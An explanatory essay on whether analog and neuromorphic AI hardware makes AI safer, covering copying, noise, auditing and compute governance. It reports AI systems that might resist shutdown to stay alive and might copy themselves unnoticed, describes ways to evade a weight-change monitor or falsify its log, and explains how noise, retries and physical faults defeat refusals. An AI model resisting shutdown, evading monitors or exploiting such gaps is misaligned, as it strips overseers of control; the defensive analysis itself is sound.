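5. AI of this kind is therefore less dangerous than digital AI.

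The first four steps follow the abstract of Hinton's May 2023 lecture, which appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). The abstract ends by claiming that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge. The fifth step, which Hinton took in a 2023 interview with WIRED, is that if sharing makes digital AI so powerful, AI that can't share should be easier to control.

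Hinton expects hardware whose models cannot be copied to use less energy and be cheaper to manufacture. According to a summary of a later lecture in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he puts the saving at roughly 256 times fewer bit operations per multiplication. A simple multiplier for two 16-bit numbers computes 256 one-bit products. However, by the earlier estimate for thermal noise, an analog circuit would need about 65 picojoules at 16 bits, far more than the H100's 1 picojoule for a multiply-accumulate. Only networks that tolerate much lower precision could therefore save energy this way.

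### How much copies can share

Digital copies of a model learn together by averaging their weight changes. Suppose three copies have the same weight, 0.50, and each trains on different documents, which gives changes of +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03. The average is +0.02, so all three set the weight to 0.52, and each learns something from documents it never read. This works because a weight of 0.50 has the same effect in every copy.

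Hinton compares this with human speech. He puts a sentence at roughly 100 bits, according to Stellar Moments. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits, which is 10 billion times as much. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds without a break would need about 1,600 years to convey a trillion bits. If the change to each connection takes 16 bits, the full update is 2 terabytes, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 40 seconds.

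Hinton has given different values for the ratio. The abstract of his June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol says that digital models share information "millions of times" more efficiently than people do, while Stellar Moments reports billions. Neither figure measures knowledge, because much of a weight update is redundant and a short sentence can be very informative to a listener who already knows the context.

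Analog machines could also teach each other using more than sentences. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, which can include the teacher's probability for every possible next token. In Hinton's example, a good teacher shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a low probability and "carrot" a much lower one, so the student also learns which mistakes are more reasonable.

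With 32,000 possible tokens, the teacher supplies 32,000 numbers per step. At 1,000 steps per second, it would take less than nine hours, or about 31 million steps, to supply a trillion numbers, as many as the model has weights. Many of those numbers repeat the same information, so real distillation can take much longer, but the gap between machines is far smaller than the comparison with speech suggests.

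### A crossbar programmed from a file

For current in-memory chips, a developer trains the model on digital hardware and keeps the model file. If a chip fails, the developer programs another from the file. If the model turns out to be unsafe, the developer can correct the file and reprogram every chip.

Hinton's first step is true of such a chip, since no two crossbars have exactly the same errors. His third step is not true of it, because the HERMES classifier kept nearly all its accuracy when it moved from a file to an imperfect device, and the same file can be loaded onto any number of devices.

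*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) concludes that a developer has to train, or at least fine-tune, a model on the system that will run it, because moving a model to analog hardware loses information. This seems too strong as a general rule. The HERMES classifier learned to tolerate random noise rather than the errors of one chip, and the rotation method for language models worked in simulation without retraining.

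Even when fine-tuning on the chip helps, it adds a correction to a shared model. If the correction is a digital adapter with 0.4% as many weights as the model, a 7-billion-weight model needs about 28 million extra weights for each chip. The owner can back up both the shared model and the adapter.

*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) defines mortal computation as computation inseparable from its physical substrate, so that its knowledge and behaviour end when the hardware fails. The paper gives a crossbar of resistive memory as an example of hardware for a mortal program, but a crossbar whose weights are also saved in a master file doesn't meet this definition.

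Their energy argument is that computing inside the memory avoids moving data. It has a similar gap, because NorthPole avoids much of that movement while storing its weights as ordinary bits, which can be copied. Giving up the ability to copy weights would save additional energy only if it let engineers use cruder devices or leave out the circuits that make chips behave alike.

### A crossbar trained in place

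Training on the device makes the second step plausible. Suppose a cell receives an input of 2 and should produce an output of 6. On an ideal device, the weight would be 3. If this device multiplies its output by an extra factor of 1.2, training stops at a weight of 2.5, because 2 × 2.5 × 1.2 = 6. On a second device, where that factor is 0.9, the same weight gives 4.5, which is 25% too low.

The training algorithm can adjust the weight until the measured output is right, without being given the factor of 1.2. In his lectures, Hinton calls for this kind of algorithm, one that can use a device's analog properties without a good model of them. His own proposal is the forward-forward algorithm, which runs the network on both real and false examples and adjusts each layer so that its units respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones.

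*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* describes another method, in which the circuit settles twice, once freely and once with its output pushed towards the correct answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its own cell in the two states. If the voltage is 0.4 volts in the free state and 0.3 volts in the pushed state, the difference is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07, and the conductance rises in proportion. Both voltages come from the real circuit, so the calculation already includes the circuit's imperfections.

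*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that such learning can compensate for manufacturing differences, but that each network becomes specialised for its own hardware. How specialised it becomes has to be measured. In the example with one cell, an engineer who measures both factors can calculate the right weight for the second device, 2.5 × 1.2 / 0.9, or about 3.33. A real array has thousands of differences that interact, including curved responses that no single factor can correct.

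The direct test would be to train a model on one chip, read out its conductances, program them into a second chip and compare the two chips' accuracy. Nobody has run this test on a language model of useful size, because nobody has trained one on analog arrays.

Without calibration, weights from another device would be useless on Georgia Tech's FPAA, but calibration reduced the typical error in a current to about 7%. So engineers could measure and correct most of the difference between nominally identical parts, though a 7% error in every weight could still harm a network that wasn't trained to tolerate it.

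An ordinary crossbar has the circuits needed to read its cells, because the cells have to be checked during programming. The owner of a crossbar trained in place could therefore record its conductances and program them into a second chip. The copy probably wouldn't be perfect, but training the second chip briefly could recover the lost accuracy. Several such chips could also exchange approximate weight changes if they started from similar weights and their responses stayed close enough.

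### Networks of nanowires

The third step fits self-assembled nanowire networks much better. Rager and Webster describe these in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A researcher puts a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface, and the wires settle into a random tangle. Electrical signals pass through the points where the wires cross.

A voltage can strengthen or weaken the connection between two crossing wires in the network by forming or breaking a thin metal filament between them. Current can also change the wiring itself by breaking a wire, which leaves a tiny gap that metal ions can later bridge.

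Each drop produces a different arrangement of nanowires. An engineer can at least match the cell in row 5, column 8 of one crossbar with the same cell of another, but the connections in two nanowire networks don't correspond in this way. Even a perfect list of every connection in one network would therefore not show how to configure the other.

These networks don't yet learn much, though. Rager and Webster know of no training algorithm that relies only on strengthening connections and rewiring, and report that current networks have mostly short-term memory. Most demonstrations instead use reservoir computing, in which researchers send an input through the untrained network, measure the voltages at several electrodes and train a simple layer to convert them into an answer. With 16 electrodes and 10 possible answers, that layer has only 160 weights. These are ordinary numbers that can be copied.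 They would be useless with another network, but training 160 new ones takes little effort.

Rager and Webster expect future nanowire devices to use physics-aware training, in which a digital computer optimises the control signals it feeds into the physical system. Researchers have already used this method to classify sounds and images with crystals and microphones. An owner could save the control signals, but they would suit only one device. Saving the training data and procedure would be more useful, because the owner could use them to train a replacement.

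| | Crossbar programmed from a file | Crossbar trained in place | Nanowire network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices differ | Yes, slightly | Yes, slightly | Yes, including the wiring |
| Model relies on its device | Little or not at all | Probably, to an unknown degree | Yes |
| Weights work elsewhere | Yes, with a small loss | Partly, after calibration or more training | No |
| Devices can pool weight changes | Yes, through the digital model | Perhaps approximately | No |
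| Knowledge survives the device | Yes | If someone reads it out or distils it | If someone distils it or repeats the training |
| Current state | Products and prototypes | Small experiments and simulations | Laboratory devices |

### Copying as an engineering problem

Kleiner distinguishes two readings of mortal computation. In the first, it is ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know. In the second, it uses properties of the hardware that go beyond ordinary digital computation. The first reading is enough to explain the crossbar examples. It makes copying a measurement problem, and measurement usually improves with effort.

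(Kleiner's own subject is consciousness. He argues that if consciousness is a computation and some animals that can't run programs are conscious, then consciousness must be a mortal computation. His proof fits only the second reading, because it treats every computation that a digital machine can perform as immortal. He also leaves open whether a digital machine could realise a mortal computation, so the argument doesn't settle whether AI can be conscious.)

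Some users of the forum LessWrong have argued, against Hinton, that a modest research field could solve the copying problem within a few years if it ever mattered. Engineers have at least three approaches. They can build the chip so that it outputs the signals between groups of layers, then train a second device to reproduce those signals one group at a time. They can distil the whole model into a digital one, then copy that freely and load it onto other analog chips. Or they can observe how parts of the network respond to many inputs and fit weights that produce the same responses, even if those weights differ from the physical originals.

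In *Hinton*, the pseudonymous LessWrong author the gears to ascension (2023) suggests combining a physical scan of the chip with distillation. The scan would give an inexact copy, which software trained to translate between devices would adapt to the new hardware. Distillation would then correct many of the remaining differences. This should work better than distillation alone, because the student would start with much of the teacher's structure.

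Copying still gets harder as designs become more brain-like. A crossbar has rows and columns that lead to converters, but a dense three-dimensional network might have connections that no wire reaches from outside, and adding wires to reach them would take up the space the design was meant to save. Reporting only the signals between a few groups of layers takes much less wiring, but it gives less information about each group. How hard a chip is to copy therefore depends on how engineers design it, and an owner who wants backups can pay for a more readable one.

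Distillation avoids having to read the weights, because it needs only the teacher's inputs and outputs. But the student learns only what the teacher's answers reveal. If the training questions are all about chemistry and cooking, the student may never learn how the teacher responds to a request for help with a crime. It could fail to inherit either a dangerous habit or a refusal.

### Fewer copies, fewer repairs

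A digital model with a trillion weights at 8 bits takes up 1 terabyte, and a 10-gigabit connection can transfer it in about 13 minutes. A thief would find a nanowire device much harder to steal, since stealing it means taking the device or spending a long time with access to its outputs. (Theft by physical measurement is a separate problem.)

The same obstacle would slow an AI system that tried to copy itself. It would have to teach a student model on other hardware, which takes computing power and a long series of exchanges. Operators would be more likely to notice this than a short file transfer. Mass replication would also be slower because, even if a factory made a million blank devices, someone would have to teach each one.

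An AI system can still do a lot of damage without copying itself. It could persuade people, write harmful software or direct ordinary digital models from a single device. Hardware that prevents copying limits how many systems have the same abilities, but it doesn't change what one of them would try to do.

Copying also has safety uses. If an update makes a digital model less safe, its developer can restore the previous version on every server. When a device that learns in use develops unwanted behaviour, its owner has to train that behaviour away, which may also change its other behaviour. If 100,000 devices have learned separately, the owner may have to diagnose and retrain each one. Identical copies also let researchers run thousands of experiments on the same model at once, and stop or restart any of them.

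Imperfect copying could therefore hinder safety researchers more than thieves. A thief would probably be satisfied with a student that does 95% of the teacher's work. A researcher who wants to know why a model misbehaved in one conversation out of 100,000 needs a copy that misbehaves in the same conversation. A student that gives the same answer as the teacher 99.9% of the time could still fail to reproduce that misbehavior.

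Mortality might also affect how a system behaves. Ororbia and Friston want to build machines whose intelligence is driven by the need to keep existing in a changing environment, and they regard this as a likely path to artificial general intelligence. From a safety perspective, that is a worrying design goal. Hinton himself expects capable AI systems to try to stay alive because it helps them achieve other goals. A system with no backup would have more to lose if its owner overwrote or scrapped it. (Switching it off need not be fatal, since phase-change and flash cells keep their contents without power.)

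Hinton has also suggested an advantage of being copyable. In the abstract of *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he writes that digital minds are immortal and didn't evolve, which should make them "less susceptible to religion and wars". This is speculation, as is the worry about mortal machines, but it shows that his fifth step doesn't follow from the other four alone. A system that can't be copied could be less able to spread but more determined to survive.

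### Why developers would rather copy

Developers who chose this hardware would lose the ability to pretrain a model once and duplicate it. In a comment on the gears to ascension's post, a user called nicky argues that such machines would therefore need to cost several orders of magnitude less than ordinary ones for buyers to choose them.

Whether this objection applies depends on how much energy teaching takes. Suppose an analog device uses a fifth as much energy per token as a digital chip, and learning from a token takes three times as much energy as generating one. If the device starts with an approximate copy of the weights and needs 1 billion tokens of further training, it has to generate 750 million tokens before it has saved as much energy as the training used. At 50 tokens per second, that takes about six months of continuous use.

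A blank device might need a trillion tokens instead, and at the same rate the energy savings would take about 475 years to make up for the energy used in training. Both figures leave out the energy for producing the teacher's answers, which many students could share. The economic case is therefore much better for hardware that can accept an approximate copy, but the safety argument is weakest for that hardware because a developer can keep a master file.

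Pooling matters even more for the first training run. A single device that read 10,000 tokens per second would take about 32 years to read 10 trillion. Developers of large digital models shorten training by splitting the data among many copies and averaging the weight changes. Without pooling, the quickest way to make a highly capable analog model would probably be to distil it from a digital one. A thief could then copy the digital model, which would still exist as a file.

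There could be exceptions, such as a cheap sensor that learns the normal vibrations of one machine. Copying what it has learned would be of little use, because another machine vibrates differently. Such devices could be mortal in Hinton's sense, but they are very different from the systems he worries about.

Hinton himself expects digital computation to be the better choice where energy is plentiful. An attendee's notes on his June 2025 Toronto talk, *Frontiers of AI*, record the conclusion that digital computation is preferable "if energy is available". TMTPost reports the same view, that digital intelligence would surpass biological intelligence if energy costs were no constraint. The developers of the largest models already spend heavily on electricity, so they have the most to gain from copying and are the least likely to give it up to save energy.

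His later safety proposals don't depend on the hardware. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called for giving AI systems "maternal instincts" so that they would protect people even after becoming more intelligent than them. According to Stellar Moments' summary of his later lecture, he also proposes an international network of institutes to study how to keep AI from wanting to take over, admits that the maternal proposal isn't very good, and thinks that far more research is needed.

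## Testing, inspecting and securing the model

How well a developer can test and inspect a model on an analog or neuromorphic chip depends on four properties:

- Repeatability: the same chip gives the same output each time it gets the same input.
- Transfer: a test result from one chip also holds for another chip running the same model.
- Access: an auditor can read the weights and the values passed between layers.
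- Stability: the chip stays as it was when the developer tested it.

A chip can have some of these properties without the others.

| Chip | Repeatability | Transfer | Access | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbar programmed from a file | Approximate | Approximate | Good | Drifts until someone reprograms it |
| FPAA | Approximate | Poor without calibrating each chip | Partial | Slow changes in charge |
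| Digital spiking chip with frozen weights | Exact, from the same starting state | Exact | Good | Exact |
| Digital chip that learns in use | Only until the weights change | Only before learning starts | Good | None |
| Analog chip that learns in use | Approximate, until the weights change | Poor | Partial | None |

GPUs don't always repeat exactly either, but their rounding differences are usually far smaller than analog noise.

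How easily an auditor can read a model's internal values depends partly on the chip's analog-to-digital converters. HERMES converts the output of every array to digital values, so an auditor can record them between layers as on a GPU. POLYN's voice chip has no converters, which saves energy but leaves few places to read a value. An FPAA user can connect an internal voltage to an output pin, but the extra wiring adds capacitance, so the measurement can slightly change the circuit.

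### A refusal decided by a narrow margin

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and has to start its answer with either "Sorry" or "Sure". It always picks the token with the higher score, and without hardware errors "Sorry" leads by 0.8. In each run, read noise changes the lead by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. "Sure" wins only if the noise lowers the lead by more than 0.8, or four standard deviations, which happens about once in 32,000 runs.

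Each chip's programming errors also shift the lead by a fixed amount.

| Fixed shift | Average lead | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1 in 32,000 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 1 in 160 |
| +0.2 | 1.0 | 1 in 3.5 million |

If these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.13, about 1% of chips have an average lead of 0.5 or less. A tester would need about 300 chips for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and about 480 runs on a chip with a lead of 0.5 for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer. Running each of the 300 chips 480 times takes 144,000 runs to test a single request, while a digital model that always picks the top token needs one run.

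The average failure rate across all chips is about 1 in 2,500, so testing only a chip with no shift would underestimate it by a factor of more than 12.

A tester who can see the scores can do much better than count failures. After 100 runs on one chip, the average lead is accurate to about 0.02, and the spread of the results gives the size of the noise. The manufacturer could screen every chip this way before shipping it. But the method assumes the noise is also normally distributed in the rare extreme cases that cause failures.

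The owner can also make the chip more reliable by averaging four reads, which halves the noise and cuts the failure rate of the chip with a lead of 0.5 from 1 in 160 to 1 in 3.5 million. The reads take four times as much energy, though, and averaging doesn't help a chip whose fixed shift is large enough to make "Sure" the usual winner.

Many services choose each token at random, with probabilities based on the scores, instead of always taking the top one. With only these two candidates and a lead of 0.8 on the usual logarithmic scale, "Sure" would be chosen 31% of the time even on perfect hardware, and read noise would hardly change that. Analog noise matters more in systems that always take the top choice, as a filter that blocks harmful requests normally would.

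Temperature also matters. Feng and colleagues found that noise rose fourfold between 25 and 100°C, and the same rise would take the noise in the example from 0.2 to 0.8. Even the chip with no shift would then give a harmful answer in 16% of runs, so a test at room temperature is weak evidence of how a device would behave in a hot car.

In *The ethics of analog AI*, Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026) discuss what the EU's AI Act would require of analog systems in high-risk uses. They expect operators to need more frequent checks and recalibration, and clear limits on where a system may run. Developers would also have to show that the system stays accurate despite ageing, environmental changes and physical interference.

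### Does noise weaken safety training?

Noise could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even if the model still does well on ordinary benchmarks. Safety training usually comes last and changes the model relatively little, so noise might disrupt the effects of that training before it damages abilities the model learned earlier.

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) tested this in software. They added random noise to the values in every layer of open-weight models, most with 2 to 9 billion weights, and gave them harmful requests that models usually refuse. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Noise raised the rate of unsafe answers in most of the models, by up to 27%.

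Qwen2.5 was the exception, going straight from clear refusals to gibberish or no answer as the noise increased. Shahani and Scheutz suggest this may be because its safety training included an additional stage of reinforcement learning. Larger models weren't consistently more robust. The 7-billion-weight Gemma was more sensitive than the 2-billion version, while the newer Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights was much more robust.

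The experiment doesn't show that an analog chip would have the same effect. For each model, the researchers looked for noise levels that changed the results but left the text readable. They found such a range for most of the models, but didn't show that real hardware falls within it. The noise also changed with every pass, as read noise does, whereas a crossbar's programming errors stay fixed between passes.

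Shahani and Scheutz also claim that deeper safety training gives no extra protection, but they tested this by training a model for longer on school mathematics and measuring its mathematics score under noise, so the result may not apply to refusals. Their claim that reasoning survives noise is only partly true. On 15 competition problems, the average number of correct answers stayed around 4 at low noise but fell to about 1 at the highest noise levels.

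None of these tests used analog hardware, and studies of analog language models have mostly measured other things. Feng and colleagues' simulated noise closely matched chip measurements they had set aside to check it. They then tested language, common sense and mathematics, but not refusals. Researchers could use the same noise model to test refusals without building a chip. A larger language model would be preferable, since the earlier language-model studies listed in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) used models with only 1 to 3 billion weights.

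Heavy quantisation, which rounds the weights to a few bits, needs its own test. The rounding errors are the same in every copy, so the developer can test one copy to find out whether they weaken refusals.

Hardware-aware training could also weaken refusals before the model reaches a chip. Shahani and Scheutz cite research in which further training on harmless tasks made models 15 to 30% less safe. They also tested an 8-billion-weight version of Llama that its developers had retrained on another model's answers. Without noise, it gave unsafe answers to 71% of the harmful requests, compared with 1% for the version with its original safety training. A developer who uses hardware-aware training should therefore retest refusals afterwards, including with the noise switched off.

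### Can auditors inspect these chips?

Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic systems are hard to audit by any of the three common methods. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends inputs and observes the outputs. A white-box audit also examines the weights and internal values. A documentation audit covers the training data and records of how the developer built the model.

The claim is wrong for a digital spiking chip with frozen weights. An auditor can repeat the black-box tests, copy the weights, and run the same network in software to examine every neuron. If the developer trained the model on GPUs, the training records are the same as for any other model.

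A programmed crossbar makes black-box audits harder, because the auditor needs many runs and several chips. A white-box auditor has to check both the model file and the chip's actual conductances, since a correct file doesn't prove the chip was programmed correctly. The crossbar doesn't affect the documentation.

The claim is much stronger for chips that learn in use. Kashif and colleagues warn that even tiny weight changes after an audit can alter how the whole network behaves. The training data also includes whatever the device's sensors pick up, possibly from people who never agreed to it. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document their data, but nobody can fully document data that the device hasn't collected yet.

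On a digital chip, the operator can still switch off learning during the audit, save the weights at regular intervals, and record the inputs so that an auditor can replay the learning. A replay on an analog chip would only approximately reproduce the original weights.

People may be able to read a model's internal values without understanding them. Kashif and colleagues say that explaining a spiking network's decision would mean comparing the timing of spikes across millions of neurons. Storing that data is manageable, since a million neurons that each send up to 1,000 spikes per second produce at most 1 gigabit per second, or 7.5 gigabytes per minute. Interpreting it is harder, because information may lie in the exact order of the spikes.

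They propose studying such a network as a physical system that settles into stable states. For example, a drone's network might have one stable state for "clear" and another for "blocked". An auditor could measure how strong a disturbance has to be to push the network from one state to the other. This measurement would show how robust the decision is, but not why the network made it.

Many spiking language models are easier to study. SpikingBrain's spike counts represent ordinary numbers, so researchers can examine them with methods already used for models on GPUs. Researchers have much less to examine in the nanowire networks that Rager and Webster describe, because those networks have no readable list of weights. When Rager and Webster wrote their post, they knew of no interpretability research on spike-based computing, and they noted that a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing devoted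 only one paragraph to misaligned AI.

Kiener and colleagues distinguish between explaining single steps of a computation and explaining what the parts of a system do. They think single steps are easier to explain in digital systems, because the steps are discrete and repeatable. The parts might be easier to explain in brain-inspired analog systems, if these consist of separate modules for vision, memory and decisions. But engineers can also build digital systems from modules, and a brain-inspired chip may not have clear ones, so this advantage would come from the modular architecture rather than from analog hardware.

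### Counting changed weights

To monitor chips that learn in use, Kashif and colleagues propose a weight-change ratio:

$$\text{WTR} = \frac{\Delta W_{\text{flags}}}{W_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\Delta W_{\text{flags}}$ is the number of weights that changed during a period, and $W_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of weights. They say many neuromorphic chips can set a one-bit flag when a learning rule changes a weight. The chip would count these flags after a fixed number of inputs and log the ratio.

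Suppose a chip has 1 million weights and normally changes 2,000 of them, or 0.2%, per 1,000 inputs. If 50,000 weights change over the next 1,000 inputs, that rises to 5%. The cause may be harmless, such as a robot moving from a warehouse to a garden, or it may be a faulty sensor or tampering. The operator can restrict the device until someone has checked it. The log doesn't contain the weights themselves, so a company could share it with a regulator without giving away its model.

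The ratio doesn't show which weights changed or by how much. If an attacker changes 10 weights that decide whether the device obeys a stop command, the ratio rises by only 0.001 percentage points. A much larger number of tiny changes, such as 50,000, might have no visible effect. Slow change can also go unnoticed, because at 0.2% per period the chip could change every weight within 500 periods without the ratio ever rising.

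The log would not record analog drift, because drift changes the conductance without a learning rule setting a flag. It would also omit changes in a neuron's threshold, unless the chip flags those too. An attacker who controls the chip might be able to falsify the log.

Two more checks would cover most of these gaps. The operator could compare the current weights with the ones the developer tested, which would reveal slow changes that add up. The operator could also regularly test the device on a fixed set of safety questions with learning switched off. In the example, this could detect a change in how the device responds to the stop command even if only 10 weights had changed. The ratio is still useful for deciding when to run these slower checks.

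### Could analog machines be more reliable?

Computability theory, the study of what different kinds of machines can compute in principle, also provides an argument that analog machines could be more reliable than digital ones. The argument concerns inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from a medical scan. A scanner often takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many images fit the data and software has to choose the simplest.

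Take an image with two pixels, $x$ and $y$, and a scanner that provides one measurement:

$$x + (1+d)\,y = 1$$

The number $d$ depends on the scanner, and the software picks the solution with the smallest $|x| + |y|$. That solution is $x = 0$ and $y \approx 0.99$ when $d$ is 0.01, but $x = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $d$ is −0.01. The bright pixel jumps from one position to the other as $d$ crosses zero.

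A digital computer can read only a finite number of digits of $d$. If they are all zero, $d$ might still be slightly positive or slightly negative. Whatever answer the computer gives, it will be far from correct in at least one of those cases. Reading more digits shrinks the range of doubtful values but never eliminates it.

*Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) proves that a similar barrier applies to standard reconstruction methods. For some problems, no digital algorithm can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy, however long it runs. This also limits any neural network trained on a digital machine.

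A companion paper, *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022), considers the Blum-Shub-Smale machine, an ideal machine that stores numbers with infinitely many digits. It can check in one step whether $d$ is above zero, and the barrier disappears for problems with real numbers. With complex numbers, which MRI scans use, the barrier disappears only if the problem is slightly modified. *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024) applies the same reasoning to legal demands for transparent algorithms. Under that paper's definition, a digital algorithm can't be transparent if the problem it solves isn't computable on a digital machine.

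Nobody can build the ideal machine, and a real crossbar would have to store $d$ as a conductance. A cell with 16 levels between −1 and 1 has steps of about 0.13, so it couldn't distinguish 0.01 from −0.01. Digital hardware using ordinary 64-bit numbers can distinguish values of $d$ trillions of times smaller, so it is much more reliable than existing analog hardware for this problem.

The scanner's measurements are also inexact, and Boche and colleagues acknowledge that with inexact inputs the barrier returns even on the ideal machine. *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (2021) examines related problems with inexact inputs on both kinds of machine. Boche and colleagues reply that this ignores the ideal machine's main strength, exact storage. Their point is fair as mathematics, but no scanner can supply exact inputs.

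Results about neural networks lead to the same conclusion. A single weight with infinitely many digits could store the answer to a yes-or-no question in each digit, including questions that no digital computer can answer. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) notes that networks whose weights can be any real number can solve problems that digital computers cannot, but that limiting the precision of their internal values makes them no more powerful than a machine with a fixed number of states.

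Noise can reduce their power further. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), analog networks with common kinds of noise can't recognise every pattern that such a simple machine can. For example, a simple machine can track whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s, but in a noisy network the stored answer will flip by accident if the input is long enough.

Boche and colleagues write that their model isn't suitable for judging current analog hardware, and that the digital barrier may have nothing to do with the instability of today's neural networks. Their argument is a good reason to be careful with guarantees about digital image reconstruction. It has little bearing on whether a language model refuses a harmful request, because the model's input is text, which a digital machine represents exactly.

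### Physical attacks and hostile inputs

An attacker with physical access to a chip can measure its power use or other physical signals. These vary with the numbers the chip processes, so they can reveal something about the weights. Digital chips carry this risk too, but many analog and neuromorphic chips are meant for small devices that an attacker can easily get, while GPUs usually sit in guarded data centres.

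*Reliable Analog Circuit Design and Computing for Ultra-Resource-Constrained Edge Intelligence* (Pal, 2026) studies an extreme case: circuits printed on flexible material for uses such as packaging and skin patches. Without the rigid casing of an ordinary chip, they are easier to measure. The usual protections against such measurements need more power and space than these devices have. The circuits also vary, drift and age more than silicon, which makes it harder to tell tampering from normal wear.

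Device variation and read noise make stealing a model's weights slower, but not impossible. Stolen weights that were trained on one chip may work less well on another because the chips' devices differ, and read noise forces the thief to take more measurements.

Noise might also protect against hostile inputs, which an attacker designs to make a model give a wrong or harmful answer. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) is about this possibility. An attack that depends on precise input values could fail when the chip's noise disturbs the calculation. An attack designed for one chip could also fail on another because each chip has different fixed errors.

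The refusal example shows that noise can also help an attacker. A hostile prompt that puts "Sure" ahead by 0.1 always succeeds on a digital chip. On a chip with noise of 0.2, it succeeds 69% of the time, but an attacker who tries twice has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A weaker prompt that leaves "Sorry" ahead by 0.1 always fails on the digital chip but succeeds 31% of the time on the noisy one. Noise therefore protects best when the attacker gets only one attempt, and limiting repeated attempts would make it more useful.

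Continuous inputs create another risk. Shamir's slides on *Deep Neural Cryptography* examine neural networks that contain a secret key and perform encryption. The key can be safe as long as the network receives only 0s and 1s, but an attacker who can also send values in between may be able to recover it quickly. Shamir and his colleagues found a provably secure way to build such networks with only a few extra layers.

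The work is about networks that calculate with real numbers, not about analog chips, but the same risk could apply to a chip connected directly to a sensor. A designer who assumes an input will always be either high or low should make sure the circuit rejects everything in between.

Attackers can also damage a chip or interfere with it while it runs. *FATCAT* (2026) reports that physical faults stopped small language models running on digital boards from refusing harmful requests. Kiener and colleagues consider analog systems especially exposed to tampering because the systems' behaviour depends so directly on the hardware, and say security for these systems has to cover physical signals as well as software.

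The errors particular to each chip could at least help reveal some kinds of tampering. Before shipping a chip, the manufacturer could record how it responds to a fixed set of inputs. If someone later swapped it for another chip with the same model, the new chip's responses would differ slightly from the record. The check would have to allow for noise and drift, so it would be better at detecting a replaced chip than a change to a few weights.

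## Oversight through control of chips

Compute governance means overseeing AI development by tracking or restricting the chips it needs. A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI has to find the hardware before anyone can test it. This approach depends on several facts about today's digital hardware that may not hold for other kinds.

### Why chips are a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms. First, chips are detectable, because a large AI system uses tens of thousands of them and dozens of megawatts, in buildings the size of several football fields. Second, they are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm. Third, they are quantifiable, because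 an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Fourth, a few companies dominate the supply. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market at 10 nanometres and below, and its most advanced processes need machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

| Property | Programmed crossbar | Digital spiking chip | Nanowire network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Less power, but possibly many more chips | Less power if few units fire | Hard to detect |
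| Excludable | Yes | Yes | Only the finished device |
| Quantifiable | Mostly | Peak speed yes, actual work less so | No agreed unit |
| Concentrated supply | Partly, since older factories can make it | Partly | No |

The supply of analog chips is less concentrated because older factories can make them, but Sastry and colleagues report that TSMC and Samsung together held 74.3% of the contract chipmaking market across all processes. Kashif and colleagues report that neuromorphic chips are made in small runs and have high design costs, so for now a regulator would have only a few makers to watch.

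Counting operations is harder with analog chips. To solve equations with 64 unknowns, a standard digital method needs roughly 175,000 multiplications and additions, while the Milan chip's circuit settles once to produce an answer. A regulator could count that settling as one operation or as 175,000.

In the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a lead author on the compute study, compares chips to uranium, a vital input that is slow, difficult and expensive to make. The comparison wouldn't hold for nanowire networks, which a researcher can make from a drop of liquid, but these networks can't yet learn anything that would concern a regulator.

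Unusual hardware could also make one part of oversight easier. If a trained model couldn't leave its device, a government could control the model by controlling the device. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models as only moderately excludable, because people can steal or share the weights. Crossbars programmed from a file don't offer this advantage, because the file can be copied.

### A training run that uses 22 kilowatts

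Suppose a developer trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations on H100s. Each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, about 40% of its 16-bit peak, and draws 700 watts. The run takes

$$\frac{10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{10}\ \text{chip-seconds}$$

and uses about 4.9 gigawatt-hours. Over 90 days, that means roughly 3,200 chips and a steady 2.25 megawatts. Hardware 100 times as efficient would need 49 megawatt-hours, or about 22 kilowatts, which is what fewer than 20 American homes use on average. An ordinary commercial building could supply that much power, and neither a satellite image nor an electricity bill would give the run away.

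But 2.25 megawatts is already inconspicuous. Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster of 20,000 H100s that draws more than 25 megawatts, and say that large data centres often exceed 100. A run of $10^{25}$ operations could therefore take place in a small part of a known data centre. Its power use wouldn't show what the chips were computing, so regulators would still need the owner to report the run.

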